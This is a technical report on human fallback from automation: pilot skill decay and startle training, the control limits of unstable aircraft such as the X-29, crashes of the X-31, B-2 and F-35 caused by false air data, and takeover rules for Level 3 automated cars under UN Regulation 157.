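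The FAA's certification guidance assumes that a pilot flying by hand takes two seconds to respond. Pilots in this experiment took that long when they knew a stall was coming. The comparison is rough because the researchers started timing when the wind began to change, before the pilots had much to notice. Still, it suggests that the two-second assumption fits pilots who expect a problem better than those who are surprised by one.

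### Which skills fade?

Another experiment in a NASA 747 simulator tested how prolonged use of automation affects manual flying. The 16 airline pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours each. Only two said they at least sometimes practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Even so, when they flew an approach this way, they kept within 300 feet of every assigned altitude and within 10 knots of 45 out of 48 assigned speeds. Their hand control and instrument scanning were a little rusty but mostly intact.

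Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to follow radio beacons and charts without the computer that normally tracks the route, which none of them had practised recently. They could still operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they had to abandon the approach, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

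The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after switching off the system that would normally warn of them.

| | Altimeter lags | Heading indicator is wrong | All airspeeds are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 of 16 pilots | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Followed the false reading into an error | 12 left their altitude | 6 left their heading | 15 came close to a stall |
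| Identified the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but many still followed the false reading. In the eye-tracking study of autopilot modes, pilots also sometimes saw information without understanding it. In the airspeed test, the pilots kept following the airspeed indicator until the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column, warned of a stall. Fourteen of the 16 then lowered the nose, unlike the pilot of flight 447, but only five added thrust. Half resolved the problem after one or two warnings, while the others had between four and 13.

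These pilots had less help than an airline crew would have. The other pilot in the cockpit was working with the researchers and had been told not to point out problems, and the usual failure messages were missing. A real crew would probably come close to a stall less often than these pilots did, but the results show how much pilots normally rely on the aircraft to diagnose failures.

Psychologists had found a similar division of skills in 1971. They trained pilots to proficiency and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Bainbridge was right that unused skills fade, but seems to have overestimated how quickly well-learned hand control fades.

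That finding is less reassuring for fly-by-wire aircraft. A 747 handles the same whether the autopilot is on or off, so pilots who hand-fly it are using a skill they learned long ago. An A330 pilot in alternate 2 law has to control roll differently than in normal law, perhaps for the first time outside a simulator. A pilot who never learned to do this well has no old skill to fall back on. The Aeroflot captain had flown many manual approaches in normal mode, but they had not prepared him to land in direct mode.

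Pilots' choice of procedure depends on their diagnosis, so it is likely to suffer too. But crews can skip a procedure for reasons other than forgetting it. In the 17 similar airspeed events BEA studied, some crews thought the procedure did not apply, and more practice at carrying out its steps would not have corrected that.

Daydreaming may be one reason diagnosis gets worse. About every two minutes, pilots in the 747 experiment were asked what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (a correlation of 0.76). Daydreaming may make pilots worse at solving problems, or pilots who are worse at solving problems may daydream more. The sample of 16 is too small to distinguish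 between these explanations.

### Varied practice

One remedy is to make simulator training less predictable. In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, 20 airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft for about 30 minutes. Ten knew what would fail and repeated the same exercise several times before moving on. The other ten practised the same types of failure in a mixed order, with different timing and wind, and had to work out each new failure before an instructor explained it.

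All 20 pilots then faced an unexpected combination of the two failures. Nine of the ten whose practice had been unpredictable landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten whose practice had been predictable. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in flight. Both groups had spent about the same time at the controls, so the results are strong evidence that varied practice helps.

The benefit of varied practice did not clearly extend to a different kind of fault. In another surprise test, the airspeed indicator slowly drifted away from the true speed. The group with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem and the other group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots more about engine and rudder failures rather than how to handle surprises in general. An airline that wants pilots to recognise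 reversions would probably have to vary the reversions in training, for example by changing the control law, cause, altitude and messages.

### Drills for the first seconds

Bainbridge thought that if a failure leaves no time to think, the response has to be automatic. If it leaves slightly more, an operator can gain time with a response practised so often that it needs no thought. Such a response could help after a startle, which can make people abandon well-learned procedures for the first idea that comes to mind, according to a study for EASA.

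*A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect* (Gillen, 2016) tested a drill with 40 two-pilot crews from a US airline. The trained crews learned to bring the nose to the horizon, set 80% power, and level the wings before analysing the problem. They had a briefing and an hour of simulator practice, while the comparison crews had neither.

Twenty of the crews then faced a failure modelled partly on flight 447, in which ice blocked the airspeed probes in cruise, the autopilot disconnected and a stall warning sounded briefly. *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) reports that the crews who had learned the drill averaged 3.72 out of 5, compared with 2.67 for the others. A score of 3 was the FAA's standard for airline pilots. All the crews recovered, and correctly identifying the problem was the best predictor of a good score.

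The drill suits this kind of reversion because pilots can do its first three steps without a diagnosis or an airspeed reading. If the pilot of flight 447 had kept the nose near the horizon, the aircraft would not have made its steep climb. But it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the drill, because the comparison crews had no extra simulator time. An hour of practice at something else might also have raised their scores. The trained crews did equally well in a second test, in which a landing gear warning forced them to abandon an approach with limited fuel. The pressure in that test built up slowly, so the training may have helped with decisions in general as much as with startle.

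The crews were also volunteers who had just finished their regular refresher training, as Gillen acknowledges. Pilots tested during an ordinary month of flying might do worse.

Other evidence comes from pilots' own accounts. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten airline pilots for *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, and followed this with a survey, *Recovery from startle and surprise* (2025). Unlike simulator studies, such accounts can show whether pilots remember and use a method for managing startle and surprise in real flights, though not whether they would have flown worse without it.

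### Stall practice and routine hand flying

Upset recovery training lets pilots practise stalls and extreme attitudes. Landman (2023) compared two ways of teaching stall recovery. One group of pilots let the stall develop, while the other started from a paused simulator and had to recover as soon as it resumed. In a later surprise test, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively but felt more time pressure. They were also better at recognising the signs of a stall, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Landman concluded that experiencing the build-up helps. The evidence is modest, but the conclusion fits flight 447, whose co-pilots had trained only on the approach to a stall.

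Routine hand flying is cheaper because it needs no simulator. It might also keep pilots' attention on the flight, since their minds wandered less when they flew the 747 by hand. But for most manoeuvres in that experiment, pilots who practised more did not fly significantly better, perhaps because nearly all of them already flew well. On an Airbus, hand flying in service means flying in normal law. It gives pilots practice at scanning the instruments and judging pitch and thrust, but hardly any at controlling roll in alternate 2 law or trimming manually in direct law, for which they need a simulator.

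### How long does training last?

Neither the experiment on varied practice nor Gillen's tested how well pilots retain their training. The Delft pilots practiced and took their test in the same session, and Jackman reports that Gillen called for research over longer intervals.

If an airline repeats a startle drill every six months and reversions happen at random times, a pilot who experiences one will on average have last practised three months earlier. In the 1971 experiment, recall and diagnosis skills had deteriorated after four months without flying. Airline pilots keep flying between training sessions, but they get almost no practice at handling reversions, so their memory of a rare procedure may fade similarly.

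A drill with four short steps should be easier to remember than rules about which protections each control law keeps, so pilots may retain it longer, but only a test months after training could confirm this.

### Can a simulator reproduce real surprise?

One objection to all these experiments is that pilots in a simulator know their lives are not at risk. They also expect something to go wrong, because they are usually in a simulator to deal with failures.

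The ratings suggest that researchers can overcome the second problem, since the pilots in the stall experiment were very surprised by a stall that came after they believed the stall exercises were over. Fear is harder to produce. The same pilots rated their startle at only 4.3 out of 10, and they were not significantly more anxious during the unexpected stall than during the expected one. Chen and colleagues also think startle in their simulator was probably weaker than in a real emergency. Most simulators also cannot reproduce sustained g-forces.

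These limits probably make the measured delays too short and the count of missed steps too low, since fear in flight would add to the effects of surprise. Their effect on the training results is less clear. A drill that works for a surprised pilot may fail for a frightened one, or it may help more because a frightened pilot is less able to improvise.

Small samples are a separate limitation, and more realistic simulators would not remove it. All 40 of Gillen's crews kept control, but if 7% of crews lost control in such a situation, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no losses among 40:

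0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.055

Experiments of this size can show that one kind of training works better than another, but they are far too small to confirm the limit of one crew in 10,000 from the earlier certification example.

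## What if the aircraft cannot be flown without its computers?

Direct law can serve as a fallback on an airliner because the airframe is stable. If a gust raises the nose, the aircraft tends to lower it again without pilot input. Designers gave up this stability in many fighters and some research aircraft to improve performance, relying on computers to keep the nose steady. With the stick connected directly to the control surfaces, the most unstable of these aircraft would diverge faster than a pilot can respond, so their fallback must still use a computer.

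### Why designers give up stability

When an aircraft's angle of attack increases, the extra lift acts at a point called the aerodynamic centre. This lift tips the nose back down if the centre of gravity is ahead of that point, and further up if the centre of gravity is behind it.

Stability usually adds drag. On a conventional aircraft, the tail pushes down to balance the wing, so the wing must carry that load as well as the aircraft's weight. Relaxed static stability means moving the centre of gravity back, so that the airframe returns only weakly to balance or diverges from it. According to NASA, this let its X-29 research aircraft avoid that extra drag.

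Supersonic aircraft have more to gain from reduced stability. The aerodynamic centre moves back as an aircraft passes the speed of sound, so an aircraft that is stable at low speed becomes too stable at high speed and needs a large balancing force. Designers can instead balance the aircraft for supersonic flight, but this makes it more unstable at lower speeds. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) reports that this was the case with the X-29.

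An unstable aircraft can also be more agile, because a small movement of the control surfaces is enough to start the nose turning. Bosworth and Cox (1989) point out in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft* that most of the effort goes into stopping it. The X-29's first control laws limited how quickly the nose could start to move, because engineers weren't yet sure they could stop it. Pilots found the aircraft sluggish in pitch.

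The X-29 had forward-swept wings with small control surfaces ahead of them. NASA and the US Air Force flew it 374 times between 1984 and 1992. In the foreword to NASA's *Sweeping Forward* (2015), a member of the team recalls joining in 1982 and reading letters from technical experts who advised against flying it because it was too unstable.

### How much delay is too much?

Suppose a gust changes the angle of attack by an amount x, and that without any correction the disturbance grows as e^(λt). The larger λ is, the more unstable the aircraft. The disturbance doubles every

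T = ln 2 / λ

seconds. The simplest correction is proportional to the disturbance, but it arrives after a delay τ, the time it takes to notice the change and move the controls:

dx/dt = λ x(t) − k x(t − τ)

Here k is the strength of the correction. If k is smaller than λ, the disturbance keeps growing. If k is too large, the pilot overshoots, because each correction suits the aircraft as it was τ seconds ago. At the upper limit, the aircraft swings back and forth at some frequency ω without the swings growing or dying away. Substituting such a swing into the equation gives

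k cos(ωτ) = λ and k sin(ωτ) = ω

Dividing one by the other and writing θ for ωτ gives

tan θ / θ = 1 / (λτ)

Between 0 and 90 degrees, tan θ is larger than θ in radians, so the equation has a solution only if λτ is less than 1. No strength of correction works if λτ is 1 or more, and only a narrow range works if it is just below 1. If λτ is 0.9, the strongest workable correction is only 17% stronger than the weakest, but if λτ is 0.5, it is about 2.5 times as strong.

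A pilot with a delay of 0.3 seconds can stabilize the aircraft only if λ is below 3.3 per second, which means a doubling time of at least 0.21 seconds. Bosworth and Cox put the X-29's doubling time at about 0.15 seconds in its worst flight condition, so a disturbance would quadruple before the pilot's first correction took effect.

The last row of the table is invented. The other X-29 values are based on figures in Grauer's paper.

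| Aircraft and condition | λ (per second) | Doubling time | λτ for a 0.3-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-29, landing approach | 1.5 | 0.46 s | 0.45 |
| X-29, Mach 0.7 at 20,000 feet | 2.9 | 0.24 s | 0.86 |
| X-59, worst condition analysed | 3.1 | 0.22 s | 0.93 |
| X-29, worst condition in Bosworth and Cox | 4.6 | 0.15 s | 1.4 |
| X-29, design point | 6.0 | 0.12 s | 1.8 |
| Slightly unstable aircraft | 0.12 | 6 s | 0.03 |

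Stein (2003), a control engineer who worked at Honeywell, the supplier of the X-29's computers, explains why some aircraft are beyond manual control by comparing the problem to balancing a stick on a fingertip. If all the stick's mass is at the top, λ is √(g/L), where L is its length, so a shorter stick falls faster. Stein calculates that balancing becomes much harder when the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half. A stick of that length has a λ of about 4.6 per second, the same as the X-29 in Bosworth and Cox's worst case. At the X-29's design point, the equivalent stick is less than 11 inches long.

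The limit of 1 applies only to proportional correction. A controller that also responds to how the disturbance is changing can tolerate more delay. For a system with one unstable mode, *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) gives a limit of

2/λ − 2/z

where z describes a tendency to respond in the wrong direction at first, and is larger when that response passes quickly. Without this tendency the limit is 2/λ, twice the simple one. This is the best that any linear controller can do if, as in the definition in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018), it has to work for every delay from zero up to the limit.

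For the X-29, with λ at 4.6, the looser limit on delay is 0.43 seconds, so an ideal controller with a human's delay could in theory stabilise it. But a controller close to this limit has almost no room for error, and a pilot would have to hold the aircraft steady continuously while reading instruments and deciding where to go.

### The computer has little room either

The X-29's computers updated their commands every 0.025 seconds, and its hydraulic actuators added a lag of roughly 0.05 seconds. If both are treated as delay, the total delay τ is about 0.075 seconds. With an instability growth rate λ of 4.6 per second, λτ is about 0.35, which is workable but leaves less margin than engineers would like.

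Feedback cannot reduce every disturbance. If it suppresses slow ones, it amplifies some faster ones, and instability makes this trade worse. For an aircraft with one unstable mode, the relationship is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = πλ

where S(ω) is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at frequency ω. Suppression makes the logarithm negative and amplification makes it positive. On a stable aircraft the two can cancel out, but on an unstable one there must be more amplification. The control system also works well only up to a certain frequency, so the designer has to fit all of the amplification below it. Stein used this relationship to estimate the worst amplification on the X-29:

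exp[(πλ + 3) / 40] = exp[(6π + 3) / 40] ≈ 1.7

The 3 is the frequency, in radians per second, up to which the aircraft has to respond well to commands, and the 40 is the highest frequency at which the hardware is dependable. Phase margin measures how much extra lag the system can tolerate. An amplification of 1.7 guarantees a phase margin of only about 34 degrees, and the usual military requirement is 45. Stein recalled that design teams had argued for years about who was failing to meet the requirement, when they could have learned from this calculation that the aircraft itself made the requirement very difficult to meet.

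Grauer checked the estimate against detailed models of the X-29 and found the method too imprecise for design work, partly because the figure of 40 depends on the control law as well as the hardware. The models still support Stein's main point. At Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet, the phase margin was 35 degrees. With the frequencies in that model, an extra delay of about 0.04 seconds would have made the aircraft unstable.

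The X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its long structure bends at about half the frequency, which narrows the frequency range in which the computers can work. Like the X-29, it could not easily meet the usual military stability margins, and its engineers worked out lower ones for its mission.

### What replaces direct law

A pilot can't take over stabilising an unstable aircraft, so designers add more computers. The F-16, the first production fighter designed to be unstable, entered service with four analogue channels and no mechanical backup. Later versions have four digital channels. With four channels, the system can vote out a faulty one and still have three to compare.

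The X-29 had three digital computers, each with an analogue backup. If one digital computer failed, the other two carried on. If two failed, the aircraft switched to the analogue computers, which could keep working after one of them failed. Early versions of Sweden's Gripen fighter also combined three digital channels with an analogue backup. An analogue computer runs no software, so a programming error in the digital system cannot disable the backup too.

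Unlike direct law, the X-29's analogue mode measured pitch rate and moved the surfaces to stabilise the aircraft. It was simpler than the digital mode, which also used acceleration and the position of the forward control surfaces. At Mach 0.9, the analogue mode would have lost control if its corrections had become 39% weaker than intended, compared with 54% for the digital mode.

Its designers had hoped to keep this backup simple by using constant gains, but simulations showed that one set could not cover the full speed range. The aircraft first flew within a restricted envelope, and engineers installed a full-envelope system in autumn 1985. That system's gains changed with the flight condition, so the backup depended on more than the pitch-rate sensor.

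This dependence matters because an unstable aircraft can lose control if its corrections become either too weak or too strong. The force on a control surface grows with the square of the airspeed, so suppose that the computers reduce their gains in the same proportion. In the X-29's digital mode at Mach 0.9, the corrections could become at most 1.78 times too strong. An airspeed reading 25% too low would be enough to cause this:

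1 / 0.75² ≈ 1.78

An iced probe can cause a much larger air-data error. Some fighters can reject such a reading and switch to fixed gains, as an A330 does. The F-16 has "standby gains", with one setting for landing gear up and another for gear down. With fixed gains, the aircraft flies acceptably over a limited range of speeds, but something has to detect the bad air data before the computers use them.

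More computers and better gains also cannot overcome the physical limits of the control surfaces. If the surfaces can push x back at a rate of U at most, the aircraft can recover only while

λx < U

Beyond that point the disturbance grows even with the control surfaces at their limits. Stein therefore warns that an unstable aircraft under computer control is only "locally stable", or stable for disturbances up to a certain size. A prototype Gripen crashed on landing in February 1989 after pitch oscillations grew out of control, although its computers had not failed. The pilot survived with minor injuries.

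Once the aircraft is beyond recovery, the remaining protection is the ejection seat.

### X-31 and B-2: false air data

On 19 January 1995, an experimental X-31, built to manoeuvre at extreme angles of attack, went out of control while returning to NASA's base at Edwards in California. The pilot ejected. According to Aviation Week's *Pitot tube icing caused X-31 crash*, the investigation board found that ice on an unheated pitot tube had led to a misconfiguration of the flight control system.

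The tube had replaced the original heated one. Flight Test Safety Fact (2024), a newsletter for flight test crews, reports that engineers had fitted it 20 months earlier and that it had since flown more than 300 times. Simulations had shown that ice in the system could cause a loss of control, but the flight rules did not specifically prohibit flying in possible icing conditions. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1995) describes the system as single-string, which indicates that the aircraft also had no second probe for comparison.

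The X-31 had reversionary modes that the pilot could select, including one with fixed gains that did not need air data, but nobody selected it in time. The pilot had noticed that the airspeed looked wrong and switched on the pitot heat, unaware that the new tube had no heater. To use the fallback, he or the control room would have had to realise that the strange reading on the display was also affecting the flight controls. They had little reason to suspect this because the aircraft flew normally until shortly before it departed from control.

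On a B-2 bomber at Guam, the false data came from maintenance. The aircraft has 24 pressure sensors, which technicians recalibrate when their readings differ. According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults computer in Guam B-2 crash*, three had become damp in the humid air and distorted the calibration. Heat would have dried them, but the technicians did not turn it on before recalibrating. When the crew turned on the heat before take-off, it dried the sensors but left the false correction in place.

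On 23 February 2008, a B-2 bomber's computers calculated the wrong airspeed and a negative angle of attack during takeoff. According to an Air Combat Command text in *Northrop Grumman B-2 Spirit Image Gallery 4*, the aircraft pitched up 30 degrees without a command from the pilots. It stalled and crashed, and both pilots ejected.

The B-2 has four flight control computers, but the same badly calibrated system supplied data to all of them. The fault was detectable earlier, on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem* reports that three damp sensors did not match the other 21, and that recalibrating them removed the discrepancy but not the moisture that caused it. Maintenance crews at Guam had identified the moisture problem in 2006, but the written procedures did not include what they had learned.

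### Two F-35s: when changing over causes the failure

An F-35A crashed at Hill Air Force Base in Utah on 19 October 2022, although every part of its flight control system had worked as designed. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023) traces the loss to a function meant to smooth changes between air data sources.

The F-35's control laws use an on-board model, a set of calculations that predicts how the aircraft will respond in its current flight condition. The model needs the angle of attack, the angle of sideslip (how far the aircraft is flying sideways) and other air data. If the computers switch from the primary source of these data to a backup, the values may jump, so the software adds a correction that normally fades over four seconds.

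The aircraft was landing about 3,000 to 4,000 feet behind another F-35. Light winds can leave an aircraft's wake lingering over the runway, so the required distance that evening was 9,000 feet, but the pilot did not know this rule was in effect.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:08:27 | The aircraft enters the wake, which disturbs the pressure at all its air data sensors |
| 18:08:29 | The computers have rejected the left probe, and the pilot gets an air data caution |
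| 18:08:30 | The aircraft leaves the wake; the pilot selects full afterburner to abandon the landing |
| 18:08:33 | The left wing drops sharply |
| 18:08:34 | The aircraft departs from controlled flight |
| 18:08:36 | The pilot ejects about 200 feet above the ground |

During the three seconds in the wake, readings from the right probe repeatedly went outside their limits and came back. Each time, the computers changed between primary and backup data and added another correction before the earlier ones had faded. For example, suppose each change added 10 degrees and the correction faded evenly over four seconds. After six changes half a second apart, the total would be

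10 + 8.75 + 7.5 + 6.25 + 5 + 3.75 = 41.25 degrees

These numbers are invented, but the actual error in the calculated angle of attack did exceed 40 degrees. The computers moved the control surfaces correctly for a flight condition that did not exist. A test pilot watching from the ground estimated that the aircraft was flying 30 to 40 degrees sideways. The normal limit for a landing approach is 8 degrees.

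F-35s had flown more than 600,000 hours without a known case like this, although their pilots regularly encountered wakes. When investigators reproduced the sensor rejections in a simulator, the simulated aircraft went out of control every time, with no apparent warning. More forceful attempts to recover made the departure more violent.

The investigators blamed the air data errors for the crash and listed the short spacing as a contributing factor. Greater spacing would probably have prevented the crash but would not have fixed the software flaw. Staying with the backup data after the first change might also have prevented the crash, much as an A330 stays in alternate law after a lasting airspeed failure, but an aircraft that does this gives up good primary data after a brief disturbance.

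Another F-35A crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska on 28 January 2025 because its computers changed to the wrong control law. Air Force investigators found that water had contaminated the hydraulic fluid in the landing gear and frozen. The nose wheel jammed at an angle after take-off, and the pilot spent about 50 minutes on a call with the manufacturer's engineers. He then made two touch-and-go landings to try to straighten the wheel.

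These attempts did not free it, and ice kept the main landing gear legs from extending fully. The weight-on-wheels sensors then indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, although it was flying. The computers switched to the ground control law, and the aircraft became uncontrollable. The pilot ejected safely.

Because the sensors agreed, the computers could have detected the error only with a different kind of measurement, such as height above the ground. A similar confusion between ground and flight contributed to the loss of elevator control on the A320 at Tallinn, but that crew could still steer with trim and thrust because the airframe was stable.

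### Fallback within the computer

In all four losses, the flight control computers were running but acted on false data. Backup computers may still be useful, because accident reports leave out the flights on which they worked. But a fifth computer or an analogue backup using the same air data would not have helped the B-2, and nothing in the Hill accident suggests that a computer needed replacing.

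The X-31 is the exception because it had a suitable fallback. Selecting that fallback automatically might have saved the aircraft, but it had only one airspeed probe, so the computers could not detect the error by comparing two probes. They would have needed to check the airspeed against something else, such as the aircraft's inertial measurements or its response to the controls.

A fallback inside the computer therefore needs protection from bad data and a reliable way to decide when the system should switch to it. Direct law is simpler in both respects, but it is an option only if a pilot can fly the aircraft without computer stabilization.

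### Why airliners relax stability only a little

The A330 and A340 reduce drag and save some fuel during cruise by pumping fuel into a tank in the tail. This moves the centre of gravity back, but not so far that the aircraft need their computers to stay stable.

Even a slightly unstable aircraft can leave a pilot time to respond. With a doubling time of six seconds, a disturbance would grow by about 60% during the four-second delay that the FAA assumes in cruise with the autopilot on:

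2^(4/6) ≈ 1.6

With the X-29's doubling time of 0.15 seconds, the same formula gives a factor of about 100 million. The aircraft would have gone out of control long before then.

An aircraft as unstable as the X-29 might meet the wording of section 25.672, the civil rule on stability augmentation, if it had enough backup channels. But the five people aboard the X-31, the B-2 and the two F-35s survived because they could eject, and airline passengers cannot. A manufacturer that wanted to build an airliner without a stable airframe would have to show that false data, as well as failed computers, could almost never defeat every remaining layer of protection.

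## How do takeover requests in automated cars compare?

An automated car can issue a takeover request while it is still driving itself, and it can stop if the driver doesn't respond. A fly-by-wire aircraft has already changed its control law by the time a chime alerts the pilots, and it has to keep flying. But two trained pilots are monitoring the aircraft, while a car's driver is often alone and may be watching a film.

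### Who is the fallback?

SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, divides driving automation into six levels. Level 0 has no automation, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere without human help. The levels between them differ mainly in who has to act when the system reaches its limits.

| Level | What the system does | What the driver may do | Who acts at the system's limits |
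|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Must watch the road throughout | The driver, possibly without warning |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a motorway | May look away, but must stay able to take over | The driver, after a takeover request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Need not be available, or even in the car | The system, which brings the car to a safe state |

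A Level 2 system is still Level 2, not Level 3, when drivers can take their hands off the wheel. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) describes a system that allows hands-free driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h, but Mercedes says drivers must always be ready to take over.

A pilot flying with the autopilot on, much like a Level 2 driver, must keep monitoring. A Level 3 driver is the only person at the controls and may stop paying attention, but must take over within seconds of a request. The closest parallel on flight 447 was the captain, who returned from a rest during the emergency.

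### Regulation 157, second by second

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has the most detailed rules for a Level 3 handover. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

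The regulation uses the term "transition demand" for a takeover request. The car must issue one when:

- it approaches a planned event, such as the motorway exit on its route
- it detects something unplanned, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings
- it detects a failure that keeps it from meeting the regulation
- the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, unfastens the seat belt or seems unavailable
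- the driver presses a pedal or switches on the indicator firmly enough to suggest that it was deliberate

For a planned event, the request must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand if the driver does nothing. The car has to wait at least ten seconds for a response, and should then normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At speed v and deceleration a, it therefore needs a distance of

d = 10v + v²/2a

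At 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), this distance is 361 + 163 = 524 metres, which the car covers in about 19 seconds. Gentler braking would need an earlier request.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, turns off films and games on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent, with vibration or another signal the driver can feel |
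| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins a minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
| 13 seconds at the earliest, in most cases | May change lanes to reach a better stopping place |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to rest, if it was travelling at 130 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s² |

The driver can take over at any point in this sequence, including during the manoeuvre. If the car stops, the system switches itself off and the driver can't use it again until they restart the engine.

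A driver who faints will not respond to anything, so the car also has to monitor the driver for signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. If it has not confirmed at least two of these signs within 30 seconds, it must give a warning, and after 15 more seconds it must issue a takeover request. At 130 km/h, a car that used all of this time could come to rest after

30 + 15 + 10 + 9 = 64 seconds

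Throughout that minute the system is still driving, and the regulation requires it to handle sudden hazards, such as another car braking or cutting in, without relying on the driver. If it can't avoid a collision by braking at less than 5 m/s², it makes an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or swerving.

The ten seconds do not apply to severe failures, such as the loss of an electronic control unit, the brakes or the power supply. The car may then begin to stop at once, and the regulation allows for the possibility that it can no longer meet all the requirements. This case most resembles an aircraft reversion because the driver gets little or no notice and the car has lost some of its abilities.

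The driver can take back control by switching the system off, or by holding the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating. After a takeover request, holding the wheel is enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. A driver who looks mainly at the road ahead counts as attentive, because gaze is much easier to measure than whether the driver understands the traffic.

### Newer rules

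Regulation 157 has changed little since 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), Supplement 4 restricts automatic lane changes and tidies the wording about restarting the system. Another supplement will go to a vote in March 2027.

A broader regulation, number 185, will probably matter more. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a UN vehicle standards forum approved it in June, along with a parallel text for countries outside the type-approval agreement. Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because on 30 July the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month period in which the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

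The new rules cover Level 3 and above. They require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Manufacturers must support this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, adds that a system with a human fallback must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

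In April 2026, regulators were still considering guidance on how automated driving systems with and without a human fallback might differ in reaching a safe state. Experts recommended removing one explanation because the working group had not fully explored the differences, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### How quickly do drivers respond?

Most takeover research measures the time from the request to the driver's first action, such as braking or turning the wheel. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, most of them in simulators. The mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

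Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a phone or tablet or doing another task that occupied their eyes. They responded faster in urgent situations, and faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone. They were also faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, so averages over repeated trials probably underestimate how long a driver's first real takeover would take.

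The spread of takeover times matters more for safety than the mean, and the two tended to rise together. As a hypothetical example, if takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, then about 0.8% of drivers would need more than 10 seconds when the median is 3 seconds. With a median of 6 seconds, about 15% would. In this example, a distraction that doubles the median can make responses slower than 10 seconds almost twenty times as common.

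Drivers can be very slow to take over when they don't feel rushed. In Eriksson and Stanton's (2017) simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, drivers who faced no urgent hazard took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. The median was 4.6 seconds if they had nothing else to do and 6.1 if they had been reading. Some of this delay was presumably voluntary. Under Regulation 157, the car could already have been braking by the time the slowest of these drivers took over.

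Regulation 157 requires cars to turn off entertainment on their built-in screens, but this doesn't stop drivers from using a handheld phone, which is one of the distractions that slow their responses most.

### How soon do they understand the traffic?

A driver can grip the wheel and look ahead long before knowing what the surrounding cars are doing. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then reconstructed the positions and relative speeds of the cars. Their accuracy on positions stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their judgement of speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

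Steering can take even longer to settle. In a simulator study, Merat, Jamson, Lai and colleagues (2014) switched the automation off either at regular intervals or after drivers had looked away from the road for a certain time. Drivers coped better with the regular intervals, which they could anticipate. After the less predictable handovers, they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. Pilots in the surprise experiments also performed worse when they were caught off guard.

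More notice helps even drivers who could respond without it. In *"Take Over!"*, Gold, Damböck, Lorenz and Bengler (2013) compared takeover requests given 5 and 7 seconds before an obstacle. Drivers with less time decided faster but generally drove worse. In a later meta-analysis, Weaver and DeLucia (2022) also found that drivers took over better with longer notice, and worse when their other task competed with driving for the same mental resources.

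Simulators may not reproduce how people divide their attention in real traffic. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) tested 30 drivers on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a hidden person. When the takeover request came, the drivers first looked away from the road towards the instruments. It took more than 15 seconds for them to watch the road as much as in ordinary manual driving. A takeover request can thus draw the driver's eyes to the wrong place, much as a stream of failure messages does in a cockpit.

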